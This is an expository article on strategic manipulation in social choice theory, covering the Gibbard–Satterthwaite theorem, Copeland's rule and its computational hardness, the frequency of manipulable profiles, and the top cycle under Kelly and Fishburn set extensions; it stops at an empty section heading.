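# Strategic manipulation of tournament-based voting and selection rules

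## Pairwise contests, choice rules and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A tournament rule chooses a winner from the results of contests between two options at a time. The contests may be matches between teams or majority votes between two candidates. The study of such rules is part of social choice theory, the mathematical theory of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Much of that theory deals with strategic manipulation, in which someone gets a better result by acting dishonestly, for instance by voting for their second choice or losing a match on purpose.

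Concern about strategic voting dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when the Chevalier de Borda, who promoted a points-based voting rule, conceded that his "scheme is only intended for the honest men". Lederer (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, quotes the remark and cites an estimate that at least 10% of voters in the United Kingdom's 2019 general election backed a party other than their favourite because they thought it had a better chance of winning.

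The best-known result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, shows that no reasonable rule for picking a single winner from three or more possible winners can rule out strategic manipulation by voters. The theorem does not cover manipulation by teams or candidates, for whom the limits on what a rule can achieve are different.

### From ballots to tournaments

A finite set of voters chooses among a finite set of alternatives. Each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties, and these rankings together form a profile. The majority margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If the margin is positive, x beats y. The majority relation records which alternative beats which, but not the size of the margins.

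With an odd number of voters, no margin can be zero, so exactly one alternative in every pair beats the other. The complete record of these results is called a tournament. A league in which every team plays every other team once, without draws, also produces a tournament, so the same theory covers elections and sport. An "alternative" is any option that can be chosen. It is called a "candidate" when it can decide whether to stand, and a "team" when it plays matches.

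An alternative that beats every other is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the eighteenth century. A tournament has at most one, since two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other, and it may have none. Three voters are enough to show this:

- Voter 1 ranks a over b over c.
- Voter 2 ranks b over c over a.
- Voter 3 ranks c over a over b.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, so a beats b by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, so b beats c. Voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so c beats a. The majority relation is therefore a three-cycle, even though each voter's ranking is transitive. Whichever alternative a rule picks, two of the three voters prefer the alternative that beats it.

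McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that every tournament is the majority relation of some profile, given enough voters. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein give a short construction in *Tournament Solutions*, which adds two voters for each pair in which x should beat y. The first ranks x, then y, then all the others in some order. The second ranks the others first, in the opposite order, then x, then y. These two voters agree that x is better than y and cancel each other out on every other pair, so x beats y by exactly two votes.

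With m alternatives there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so the construction uses m(m−1) voters, which is always an even number. An odd electorate works too, because one extra voter shifts each margin by only one and cannot reverse any result. Shelah, in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, credits Stearns with a construction that needs only m voters, and later work reduced the number to the order of m/log m. Brandt and colleagues point out that no fixed number of voters is enough to produce every tournament.

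By McGarvey's theorem, every tournament can arise from some electorate's votes, so the designer of a voting rule based on pairwise results cannot dismiss an awkward tournament as impossible. Any method that a sports federation uses to pick a champion from a table of wins and losses is also, formally, a voting rule.

### Rules and honest ballots

A single-winner rule returns one alternative for every input. A set-valued rule returns a non-empty set of alternatives, and a further procedure picks the winner from it. A randomized rule gives each alternative a probability, and a lottery with those probabilities picks the winner. Any of the three is Condorcet-consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner with certainty whenever there is one. Condorcet-consistency does not restrict the choice from a tournament without a Condorcet winner, which is where tournament rules mostly disagree.

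A single-winner rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a better outcome by misreporting preferences, whatever the other voters do. Most familiar rules are not strategyproof, as small examples can show. Conitzer and Walsh give one in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* using plurality voting, where the alternative with the most first places wins and ties go to the alphabetically earlier name. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes honestly, all three alternatives tie and a wins, which is voter 3's least preferred outcome. If voter 3 ranks b first instead, b wins.

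Conitzer and Walsh argue that such manipulation can do harm, even when a voter merely settles for a compromise, as voter 3 did. A well-liked alternative may lose because everyone expects it to do badly, and the ballots then don't show how popular it really was. Well-informed voters gain influence while others lose it, and people put effort into working out how to vote that they could have used elsewhere. Lederer adds that a Condorcet-consistent rule can find the Condorcet winner only if voters report their true preferences. If they misreport, the rule may follow a majority relation that does not exist.

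### What the theorem states

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that return a single winner for every profile and let voters submit any ranking of the alternatives. At least three alternatives must also be possible outcomes, meaning that each wins under some profile. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is dictatorial, so the same voter's favourite among the possible outcomes wins in every profile.

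The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently, confirming an older conjecture. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, limited the claim to voting systems "in which chance plays no role". Conversely, every dictatorship is strategyproof, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters.

Each condition is there for a reason.

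The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only to rules with at least three possible outcomes. With two alternatives, simple majority voting treats all voters alike and is strategyproof, because a voter who reverses an honest ballot can only help the alternative she likes less. With more alternatives, a rule can keep both properties by fixing two of them in advance and holding a majority vote between those two, but then none of the others can win.

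*All rankings allowed.* Suppose that the alternatives lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and that each voter has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. Such preferences are single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the rule can choose the median voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median can move the median only by claiming a favourite to its right, which moves the outcome further from her true favourite. The rule is strategyproof, has no dictator, and always chooses the Condorcet winner. But Conitzer and Walsh observe that no rule can make preferences single-peaked when they are not. Rejecting ballots that are not single-peaked would only force some voters to misreport.

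The rule must always choose a single winner, so it must break every tie without using chance. Critics attack this condition most often, because if voters split evenly between two alternatives, any fixed choice between them is arbitrary.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any Condorcet-consistent single-winner rule for at least three alternatives and at least three voters, with no restriction on the rankings, lets some voter gain from a false ballot in some profile. Every alternative is a possible outcome under such a rule, since each is the Condorcet winner in some profile. No voter is a dictator, because the others can all rank a different alternative first and make it the Condorcet winner.

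"Always" here means that a suitable profile exists. The theorem does not show how common such profiles are, and Lederer cites results showing that, under several rules, one voter in a large electorate is unlikely to be able to change the outcome to her advantage.

### How the proof works

Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a complete proof, following one that Sen published in 2001. The proof first turns strategyproofness into a condition on how the winner responds to changed ballots, then shows that this condition allows only one decisive voter.

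Every strategyproof rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity, which means that if x wins and a voter changes her ballot so that every alternative that was below x stays below x, then x still wins. Suppose instead that y wins after the change. If the original ballot ranks y above x, a voter who sincerely holds that ranking gains by submitting the new ballot. If it ranks x above y, so does the new ballot, and a voter who sincerely holds the new ranking gains by submitting the old one. The rule is therefore manipulable in both cases. By the same reasoning, if a voter moves one alternative other than the winner and keeps the others in the same order, the winner either stays the same or becomes the alternative that moved.

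We assume for simplicity that every alternative is a possible outcome. The rule then satisfies unanimity, meaning that an alternative everyone ranks first must win. To see why, suppose x wins at some profile and every voter then raises x to the top of their ballot. Then x still wins, and it continues to win however the voters rearrange the alternatives below it. It also follows that y cannot win if everyone prefers x to y. If y did win, raising x to the top of every ballot would put nothing new above y, so y would still win, which contradicts unanimity.

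Suppose two voters have different favourites, a for the first and b for the second, but a third alternative c wins. If the first voter moves b up to second place, the winner must be b or c, because only b has moved. Both voters now prefer b to c, so b wins. If the second voter then moves a up to second place, b still wins because it stays at the top of that ballot. By the same argument, a would win if the voters made these changes in the opposite order. The same profile would then have two winners, which is impossible. The winner is therefore always the favourite of one of the two voters.

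It remains to show that the same voter's favourite always wins. Suppose a wins in some profile where the first voter's favourite is a and the second voter's is b. Then a wins in every profile with those two favourites. If b won in one of them, Maskin monotonicity would again give two winners, a and b, in a single profile where each voter ranks the other's favourite second.

A third alternative, c, extends the first voter's power to other pairs. If the first voter raises c to the top of her ranking, the winner must be a or c, because only c has moved. The winner must also be some voter's favourite, so it is b or c. Hence c wins, and the first voter again gets her favourite. Similar steps, some applied in reverse, lead from the pair of favourites (a, b) through (c, b) and (c, a) to (b, a), where the voters have exchanged favourites and the first voter's favourite still wins. These steps are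 unavailable with only two alternatives, and a rule that elects a unless both voters want b is then strategyproof and has no dictator.

The result extends to more than two voters by induction. If the first two of n voters must submit identical ballots, the rule becomes a strategyproof and unanimous rule for n−1 voters, which has a dictator by the induction hypothesis. If the dictator is one of the other voters, that voter also dictates the original rule. If the dictator is the combined pair, the two-voter result implies that one member of the pair dictates whenever the other voters' ballots are fixed. The dictator must be the same member however the others vote, because a voter whose ballot changed the dictator could exploit the change.

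The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can also be proved in several other ways. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) derives the same monotonicity condition from strategyproofness, then cites the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a single-winner rule is a dictatorship if it satisfies this condition and each of three or more alternatives can win. *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Baryshnikov and Root, 2023) uses algebraic topology. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) gives a proof, checked line by line by a computer, that starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking.

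### Rules that return sets, lotteries or rankings

Set-valued and randomized rules drop the condition that the rule itself must select a single winner without using chance, but they keep the other two conditions. They also change what counts as manipulation, because a voter's ranking of alternatives does not determine how that voter compares sets or lotteries.

A voter who ranks a over b over c may or may not prefer the set {a, c} to the set {b}, depending largely on how the final choice between a and c will be made. Under cautious assumptions about how voters compare sets, some attractive set-valued rules are strategyproof. Conitzer and Walsh point out that if voters know ties go to the alphabetically first member of the set, the set-valued rule and the tie-break together form a single-winner rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The strategyproofness results therefore hold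 only while the final choice is left unspecified and voters respond to that uncertainty as the results assume.

A voter's ranking also doesn't always determine which lottery she prefers. A voter who ranks a over b over c might prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c, or the reverse. If her utilities for a, b and c are 3, 2 and 0, she prefers b, because the lottery's expected utility is only 1.5. If they are 3, 1 and 0, she prefers the lottery. A randomized rule is therefore usually defined as strategyproof if honesty maximizes a voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking.

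In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) showed that every randomized rule that is strategyproof under this definition is a probability mixture of unilateral rules, where only one voter can affect the outcome, and duple rules, where only two fixed alternatives can win. Drawing a voter at random and electing that voter's favourite is a mixture of unilateral rules, and drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules. Both treat all voters equally, which no dictatorship does, but each draw ignores either all ballots but one or all alternatives but two. Lederer shows that Condorcet-consistency conflicts even with notions of strategyproofness much weaker than Gibbard's.

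*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (February 2026) shows that manipulation is also a problem for rules that return a full ranking rather than just a winner. It considers rules that treat all voters equally and rank x above y whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategyproof if there are five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four.

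When exact strategyproofness is unattainable, one can still measure how much a voter could gain by misreporting her preferences. Her regret is the most she could gain this way, given what everyone else reports. A rule is ε-strategyproof if no misreport raises a voter's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than ε.

### Voters, candidates, teams and pairs

Four kinds of manipulator can interfere with a tournament rule, and each has a different power over the results.

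An honest ballot that ranks x above y adds one to the majority margin of x over y, and reversing that ranking lowers the margin by two. With an odd number of voters, this changes the winner of the contest only if x was ahead by exactly one vote. A voter can therefore make the alternative she prefers lose a close contest, but she cannot make it win a contest it would otherwise lose, because her honest ballot already counts in its favour. A single false ballot may reverse several contests at once.

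A candidate that withdraws removes all its contests from the record, and may do so to change the winner to one it prefers.

In *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament*, Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz assume that a team can throw a match it would have won but cannot choose to beat a stronger opponent. A rule is monotone if no team can raise its own chance of winning the tournament by throwing a match. This condition concerns match results, unlike Maskin monotonicity, which concerns ballots.

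Two teams can reverse the result of their match in either direction by agreeing which of them will lose. They gain if neither would have won the tournament before the reversal and one of them wins it afterwards. Altman and colleagues call a rule pairwise nonmanipulable if no pair can gain in this way.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only manipulation by voters. It assumes agents who are not themselves alternatives, and who may hold any ranking of the alternatives and report any other. In the remaining cases, the players are the alternatives. A team in the basic model wants only its own victory and has no ballot to misreport, so it can manipulate only by deliberately losing matches. Dictatorship, as used in the theorem's conclusion, also loses its meaning here, because each team's favourite is itself and a rule under which one team "dictates" is simply a rule that always selects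 that team.

Rules that are safe against teams acting alone are easy to find, even where safety against voters is impossible. For example, Copeland's rule, which selects the alternative with the most pairwise victories and breaks ties in a fixed order, is monotone because throwing a match can only lower a team's own number of victories. But as a voting rule it is Condorcet-consistent, so with at least three alternatives and three voters, some voter can manipulate it.

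A rule that protects against one kind of cheating by teams may not protect against the other. Altman and colleagues give the example of a rule for two teams that awards the title to the loser of their only match. The teams cannot jointly gain by fixing the match, since one of them wins the title either way, but each has an incentive to lose.

When a rule uses chance, the harm from fixing a match is a matter of degree. A rule is 2-SNM-α if no two teams can raise the sum of their winning probabilities by more than α by fixing the match between them. The condition k-SNM-α extends this to groups of up to k teams that fix the matches among themselves. Under a deterministic single-winner rule, any two teams' winning probabilities sum to 0 or 1, so 2-SNM-0 is equivalent to pairwise nonmanipulability.

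## Copeland's rule: voters who misreport when one winner must be chosen

Copeland's rule gives each alternative one point for every alternative it beats, and the alternative with the most points wins. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, count wins minus losses, which produces the same order when no pairwise contest is tied. Alternatives often tie on points, so a single-winner version needs a tie-break. Altman and colleagues choose the leader that comes first alphabetically, but any fixed order would work.

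The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, with at least three alternatives and three voters, every Condorcet-consistent single-winner rule can be manipulated by some voter. Copeland's rule is Condorcet-consistent however ties are broken, because among m alternatives a Condorcet winner has m−1 points and every other alternative has at most m−2.

*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) also applies the theorem to two-voter elections, for Condorcet-consistent rules that treat both voters equally. Equal treatment matters because, with two voters, an alternative beats all the others only if both rank it first. A dictatorship that always elects voter 1's favourite is therefore Condorcet-consistent, and it is also strategyproof.

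### The same lie in every three-cycle

A voter can gain by misreporting her ranking even with only three voters and three alternatives. In the three-cycle from the previous section, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so each alternative has one point. Suppose the tie-break picks c, the last choice of voter 1, who ranks a over b over c.

Voter 1 can do better by swapping her top two alternatives and reporting b over a over c. Then b beats her favourite, a, by two votes to one and still beats c, so b is the Condorcet winner and is elected. Voter 1 gets her second choice instead of her last, c.

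The argument does not depend on how Copeland's rule counts points. Every Condorcet-consistent single-winner rule must elect b after the lie. Before the lie, it must pick a, b or c, and one of the three voters ranks that alternative last. That voter gains by swapping her top two:

| Winner in the three-cycle | Voter who ranks it last | Honest ballot | False ballot | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
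| a | 2 | b, c, a | c, b, a | c |
| b | 3 | c, a, b | a, c, b | a |
| c | 1 | a, b, c | b, a, c | b |

The example extends to any larger odd number of voters by adding pairs with opposite rankings, who cancel each other out in every contest. It also extends to more alternatives if the three original voters rank the new ones below a, b and c. If the rule picks one of the new alternatives in the original profile, any of the three voters can gain by swapping her top two.

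A voter can gain almost the full range of the utility scale by lying. If voter 1 values a at 1, b at 0.99 and c at 0, her lie raises her utility from 0 to 0.99. Her value for b can be arbitrarily close to 1, so with an odd number of at least three voters, no Condorcet-consistent single-winner rule is ε-strategyproof for any ε below 1. The argument holds only if the rule picks one alternative in the cycle, which a rule that returns a set or a lottery need not do.

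### When a Condorcet winner always exists

If every profile the voters may report has a Condorcet winner, the rule that elects it is strategyproof. Let x be the Condorcet winner under honest ballots, and let y be an alternative that some voter prefers to x. Her honest ballot already counts for y against x, so x still beats y whatever she reports, and y cannot become the Condorcet winner. The same argument applies to a group of voters who all prefer y to x, so no coalition can gain either.

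Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, call this result the folk theorem. They stress that the honest profile and the false one must both have a Condorcet winner. A small change to the example shows why. If voter 3 ranks c over b over a, and voters 1 and 2 keep their rankings, b beats both a and c and wins. But if voter 3 reports c over a over b, a beats b, the three-cycle returns, and the tie-break elects c, her favourite.

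By symmetry, voters can use a similar lie whichever alternative the rule picks in the three-cycle. Campbell and Kelly report the general result that if a rule is defined for all profiles and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, voters can manipulate it from some honest profile that has a Condorcet winner.

Their main theorem concerns the set of all profiles that have a Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters and at least three possible winners, the only strategyproof rules on this set are dictatorships and majority rule, which elects the Condorcet winner. This adds just one rule to those that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows. If individual voters may also have cyclic preferences, majority rule is the only strategyproof rule, because a voter who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x may have no favourite for a dictatorship to elect.

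Campbell and Kelly's theorem depends on the number of voters. With two voters, a profile has a Condorcet winner only if both have the same favourite. A rule that always elects voter 1's second choice is therefore strategyproof, because voter 1 cannot move her favourite into second place without leaving the permitted set of profiles. Campbell and Kelly left open whether the theorem holds for even numbers of voters from four upwards. For those numbers, they could prove it only for rules that neither single voters nor pairs of voters can manipulate.

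Permitting fewer profiles can make more rules strategyproof. Suppose x, y and z lie on a line from left to right and preferences are single-peaked. Electing the leftmost of the voters' favourites is then strategyproof, because a voter who does not already get her favourite can only move the outcome further left, away from it. The rule is not strategyproof on the larger set of profiles that have a Condorcet winner. If two voters rank y first and a third ranks z over x over y, the rule elects y, but the third voter can get x by ranking it first. Both profiles belong to the larger set because y is the Condorcet winner in each.

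Campbell and Kelly concede that their restriction is hard to apply, because whether a voter may submit a given ballot depends on what everyone else submits. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, restrict each voter's preferences separately. They fix a list of rankings that voters may hold, and assume an infinitely large electorate so that exact ties are negligible. The list contains a Condorcet cycle if three of its rankings order the same three alternatives as xyz, yzx and zxy.

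They prove that majority rule satisfies the following six conditions exactly when the list contains no Condorcet cycle:

- No coalition of voters can gain by misreporting.
- The rule treats all voters equally.
- The rule treats all candidates equally.
- A candidate cannot win if every voter prefers the same other candidate on the ballot.
- Ties almost never occur.
- The winner still wins if some of the losers leave the ballot.

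They also prove that no other rule can satisfy all six conditions on any list. The main step concerns two candidates, x and y. Suppose 60% of voters prefer x, but y wins. Because the rule treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, x must win when 60% prefer y. But then a third of those who prefer y could claim to prefer x. The ballots would again be 60% for x, so y would win, as the liars want. The condition on losers leaving the ballot extends the result to more candidates.

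Voters in a public election can usually submit any ranking, even one that nobody holds. Dasgupta and Maskin extend majority rule to such cases. If there is no single Condorcet winner, their rule draws the winner at random from the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. They prove that this rule is also strategyproof when the list of true preferences has no Condorcet cycle, but they assume that any chance of a worse result deters a voter from lying. In the example above, voter 3's lie would replace a certain win for b with an equal chance of a, b or c winning. If she values c at 1, b at 0.3 and a at 0, the lie raises her expected utility from 0.3 to about 0.43, so she gains from it under the expected-utility definition.

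Dasgupta and Maskin cite evidence, including a study of American Psychological Association presidential elections, that real elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner. This suggests that voters can seldom exploit an existing cycle. It is weaker evidence against lies that create a cycle, since the profile had a Condorcet winner before voter 3 lied.

### How hard it is to find a profitable lie

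A voter who wants to manipulate an election must find a ballot that improves the result for them. With ten alternatives, there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that this search could take long enough to protect an election, even from a voter who knew everyone else's ballot.

Copeland's rule with a fixed tie-break offers no such protection, because a simple procedure finds a ballot that elects the voter's chosen alternative, x, if one exists. The voter ranks x first, then fills each following place with any remaining alternative that can go there without stopping x from winning. If no alternative fits, no ballot can elect x. The procedure works because ranking an alternative lower never raises its score, and it takes at most about m² checks. Bartholdi and colleagues show that it also works for plurality voting and Borda's points-based rule.

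Second-order Copeland, which has a more elaborate tie-break, is harder to manipulate. For each alternative tied on points, it adds up the points of the alternatives it beat, and the alternative with the highest total wins. Chess federations use this tie-break or close variants. The simple procedure can fail here because changing the order of two weak alternatives also changes the totals of every leader that beat them.

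Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a voter can manipulate second-order Copeland is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists generally believe that no such algorithm exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "the first variable is true" or "the second variable is false", and holds if at least one of them is met. The election has a candidate for each clause, a candidate for each condition, a candidate x whom the manipulator wants to elect, and some others included to adjust the scores.

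The other voters' ballots tie the contest between "true" and "false" for each variable and settle every other contest by two votes, so the manipulator can decide only the tied contests. All the clause candidates have as many points as x but trail it by three in the tie-break. Each has beaten the candidates for its three conditions and catches up with x only if all three win their remaining contests. If a condition counts as holding when its candidate loses, x wins outright exactly when every clause holds. Finding the right ballot therefore means solving the puzzle, and k variables allow 2^k combinations of true and false.

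Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that this result shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate, not how many. With three alternatives, a voter needs to try only six ballots. Even with many alternatives, a voter in most real elections might find a helpful lie by using a rule of thumb.

### How often a profitable lie exists

With three voters and three alternatives, Copeland's rule is manipulable in 24 of the 216 possible profiles, or one in nine. Twelve of these produce a three-cycle, and some voter can gain in each. In the other twelve, a voter can gain by creating a three-cycle, as voter 3 did above. In the remaining 192 profiles, a Condorcet winner wins and no voter can gain.

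For larger elections, researchers have looked for a minimum share of manipulable profiles that applies to nearly all rules. They usually assume that voters' rankings are independent and that all rankings are equally likely. The minimum depends on the rule's distance from strategyproofness, δ, which is the smallest share of profiles whose winner would have to change to make the rule strategyproof.

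Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues proved in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) that, with three alternatives and n voters, the manipulable share is at least Cδ⁶/n for some constant C. If the rule treats all alternatives equally, the bound improves to C′δ²/n, where C′ is a different constant. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the approach to four or more alternatives, but only for rules that treat all alternatives equally. Their result therefore doesn't cover Copeland's rule with a fixed tie-break, because the tie-break favours some alternatives over others.

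Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. They proved that for n voters and m ≥ 3 alternatives, the manipulable share is at least

δ¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

The proof treats each profile as a point and connects two points if the profiles differ in one ballot. The rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner. Every manipulable profile lies on a boundary between regions, because one voter's lie changes the winner. The proof shows that a rule that is far from strategyproof has many boundary points where a voter gains by lying.

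The bound is far too low to estimate how often manipulation is possible. For three voters and three alternatives it is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, while the true share for Copeland's rule is one in nine. Mossel and Rácz wanted to show that, for a given δ, the manipulable share cannot shrink exponentially as voters or alternatives are added, and they did not try to find the best possible bound.

Mossel and Rácz also considered a random lie, in which a randomly chosen voter shuffles four neighbouring alternatives on her ballot. It succeeds with probability at least δ¹⁵ / (10⁴¹ n⁶⁸ m¹⁶⁷). Computational difficulty, in the sense of NP-completeness, therefore does not prevent a computer from finding some profitable lies by trying ballots at random, although this guarantee is also too weak to show that the method would be practical.

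Their paper left the best possible bound open. For plurality voting, the share of manipulable profiles falls in proportion to 1/√n, but the number of voters who could gain by misreporting in such a profile is proportional to n, so the expected number of these voters grows with √n. Mossel and Rácz asked whether any reasonable rule that treats all voters equally could do better, and what happens if some rankings are more likely than others.

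When all rankings are assumed to be equally likely, close contests are common, so single votes matter more often. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) instead assumes that a share θ of the voters have the same ranking and the rest vote at random. With n voters, the expected margin in every contest is θn votes. In a large electorate, a single voter can therefore hardly ever reverse a contest, and changing the winner under Copeland's rule would almost always take a coalition whose size grows with the electorate.

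### Rules that return a whole ranking

A rule that returns a full ranking instead of one winner falls outside the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* defines strategyproofness for such rules using the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings order differently. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring its output closer to her true ranking by submitting a false one. A rule is majority-consistent if it returns the majority relation whenever that relation is a ranking.

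With three alternatives, the Kemeny rule has both properties, given a suitable tie-break. It returns a ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. Under this rule, voter 1 no longer gains from the lie in the three-cycle. Suppose that for the original profile the rule returns c over a over b, which is at distance 2 from her true ranking. If she swaps a and b on her ballot, the majority relation becomes b over c over a, which is also at distance 2. She would still gain if she cared only about first place, so the positive result depends on how voters compare rankings.

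With four or more alternatives, no majority-consistent rule is strategyproof if there are at least nine voters, though the proof does not cover 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters. For exactly four alternatives, a computer-assisted proof covers all cases with three or more voters.

Under the Kemeny rule, a voter can sometimes misreport her ranking to get a result closer to her true one. Suppose five voters submit the rankings abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb, each written from best to worst. The rule returns dabc, which differs from the fourth voter's ranking on four pairs. If she reports cbda instead, the rule returns cdab, which differs from her true ranking on three.

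The general proof uses two profiles of nine voters that differ only in voter 3's ballot. In each profile, certain changes to one voter's ballot make the majority relation a ranking, so majority-consistency fixes the new output. If the rule is strategyproof, that voter must not prefer the new output to the original. Five such comparisons leave only adcb as the output for the first profile, and another five leave only dcba for the second. Voter 3's true ranking in the first profile is dbac, which is at distance 3 from adcb but only 2 from dcba, so she gains by submitting her ballot from the second profile.

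*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* also measures how much a voter can gain by lying. It counts the pairs of alternatives on which the output agrees with her true ranking and finds the largest factor by which a lie can multiply that number. With ten alternatives, this factor is between 35 and 45 for the Kemeny rule and 8 for the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders alternatives by the worst position any voter gives them.

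## The top cycle: a rule that returns a set of winners

When a single-winner rule picks one alternative from a three-cycle, some voter ranks it last and can gain by lying. A set-valued rule can instead return all three alternatives and leave the final choice to a lottery, a chairperson or a committee. Whether that voter still gains from lying depends on how she compares sets of possible winners. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, make a cautious assumption about these comparisons and prove that, under a few further conditions, the top cycle is the only strategyproof set-valued rule.

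### Dominant sets

A non-empty set of alternatives is dominant if every alternative in it beats every alternative outside it. A Condorcet winner forms a dominant set on its own. The set of all alternatives is always dominant, because nothing lies outside it, so every election has at least one dominant set.

Suppose three voters rank five alternatives from best to worst:

- Voter 1 ranks a, b, c, d, e.
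- Voter 2 ranks b, c, a, e, d.
- Voter 3 ranks d, c, a, b, e.

Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. All three beat d because voters 1 and 2 rank d below them. Alternative e loses every contest. The dominant sets are therefore {a, b, c}, {a, b, c, d} and the set of all five.

Given any two dominant sets, one always contains the other. Otherwise, each would have a member missing from the other, and those two alternatives would have to beat each other, which is impossible. Every election therefore has a smallest dominant set, called the Smith set. The top cycle is the rule that returns this set, and Dasgupta and Maskin's rule draws a winner from it at random. In the example, the top cycle returns {a, b, c}, even though voter 3 ranks d first and nobody ranks c first.

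Another way to find the top cycle is to follow chains of victories. An alternative belongs to the top cycle if a chain leads from it to every other alternative. In the example, c lost to b but beat a, which beat b, so a chain leads from c to b. No chain leads from d to a, b or c, because d beat only e. If two alternatives tie, which can happen with an even number of voters, a chain may run between them in either direction.

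### Preferences over sets

Researchers use a preference extension to derive a voter's preferences over sets of alternatives from her ranking of the individual alternatives. Asking voters to rank the sets directly would be impractical, since ten alternatives have 1,023 non-empty subsets.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and Brill consider it safe to assume that a voter who ranks a over b over c prefers {a} to {b, c}. Whether she prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c} depends on what she knows about the final choice.

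Under Kelly's extension (1977), a voter prefers one set to another only if she likes every alternative in the first at least as much as every alternative in the second. This suits a voter who knows nothing about how the final choice will be made. If she prefers a to b, she does not prefer {a, b} to {a, b, c}, because the final choice could be b from the smaller set and a from the larger one.

Fishburn's extension compares more sets. Voter i prefers a set X to a different set Y if

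X \ Y ≻ᵢ Y and X ≻ᵢ Y \ X.

Here X \ Y contains the alternatives in X but not in Y, and ≻ᵢ means that voter i prefers everything on the left to everything on the right. When the outcome changes from Y to X, she must prefer each added alternative to everything in Y, and each alternative in X to everything removed. If the change adds nothing, the first condition holds automatically, and if it removes nothing, the second does.

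Brandt and Lederer mention two justifications for this definition. In one, a chairperson picks her favourite from the winning set, and the voter does not know the chairperson's ranking. The voter prefers X to Y if X never leads to a worse choice than Y, whatever the ranking, and sometimes leads to a better one. The voter therefore prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c}, because removing c gives her something better if the chairperson likes c best and changes nothing otherwise. But she cannot compare {a, b} with {a, c}. A chairperson who ranks b over a over c would choose b from {a, b} and a from {a, c}, while one who ranks c over a over b would choose a from {a, b} and c from {a, c}.

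In the other justification, a lottery makes the final choice. Each alternative has a fixed weight, and its chance of being drawn from a set is its share of the set's total weight. The voter does not know the weights. She prefers set X to set Y if X gives her a higher expected utility for all possible weights and all utilities that fit her ranking. Removing c from {a, b, c} raises the chances of a and b by the same factor, so it always helps her.

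A set-valued rule is Fishburn-strategyproof if no voter can obtain a set she prefers under Fishburn's extension by casting a false ballot. Kelly-strategyproofness is the same condition with Kelly's extension. It is weaker because a voter who prefers one set to another under Kelly's extension also prefers it under Fishburn's. In both cases, moving to a set she cannot compare with the honest result does not count as a gain.

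Voter 1's lie in the three-cycle is such a move. When she swaps a and b on her ballot, the top cycle changes from {a, b, c} to {b}. This removes c, her last choice, but also a, her favourite, so she does not prefer the new set under Fishburn's extension. Under Copeland's rule with a fixed tie-break, by contrast, she knew that c would win, so lying could not make her worse off.

Many other set-valued rules fail even Kelly's test. Brandt and Lederer give an example with five voters, of whom two rank a over b over c, two rank c over a over b, and the fifth ranks b over c over a. Plurality voting returns {a, c}. If the fifth voter ranks c first instead, it returns {c}, which removes her last choice without losing anything she prefers. The top cycle returns {a, b, c} for the honest ballots, so the same lie would also remove b, her favourite. Lederer notes that voters can manipulate Copeland's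 rule even when the honest and manipulated ballots each produce a single winner, where no assumption about how voters compare sets can rule out the manipulation.

### The Duggan–Schwartz theorem

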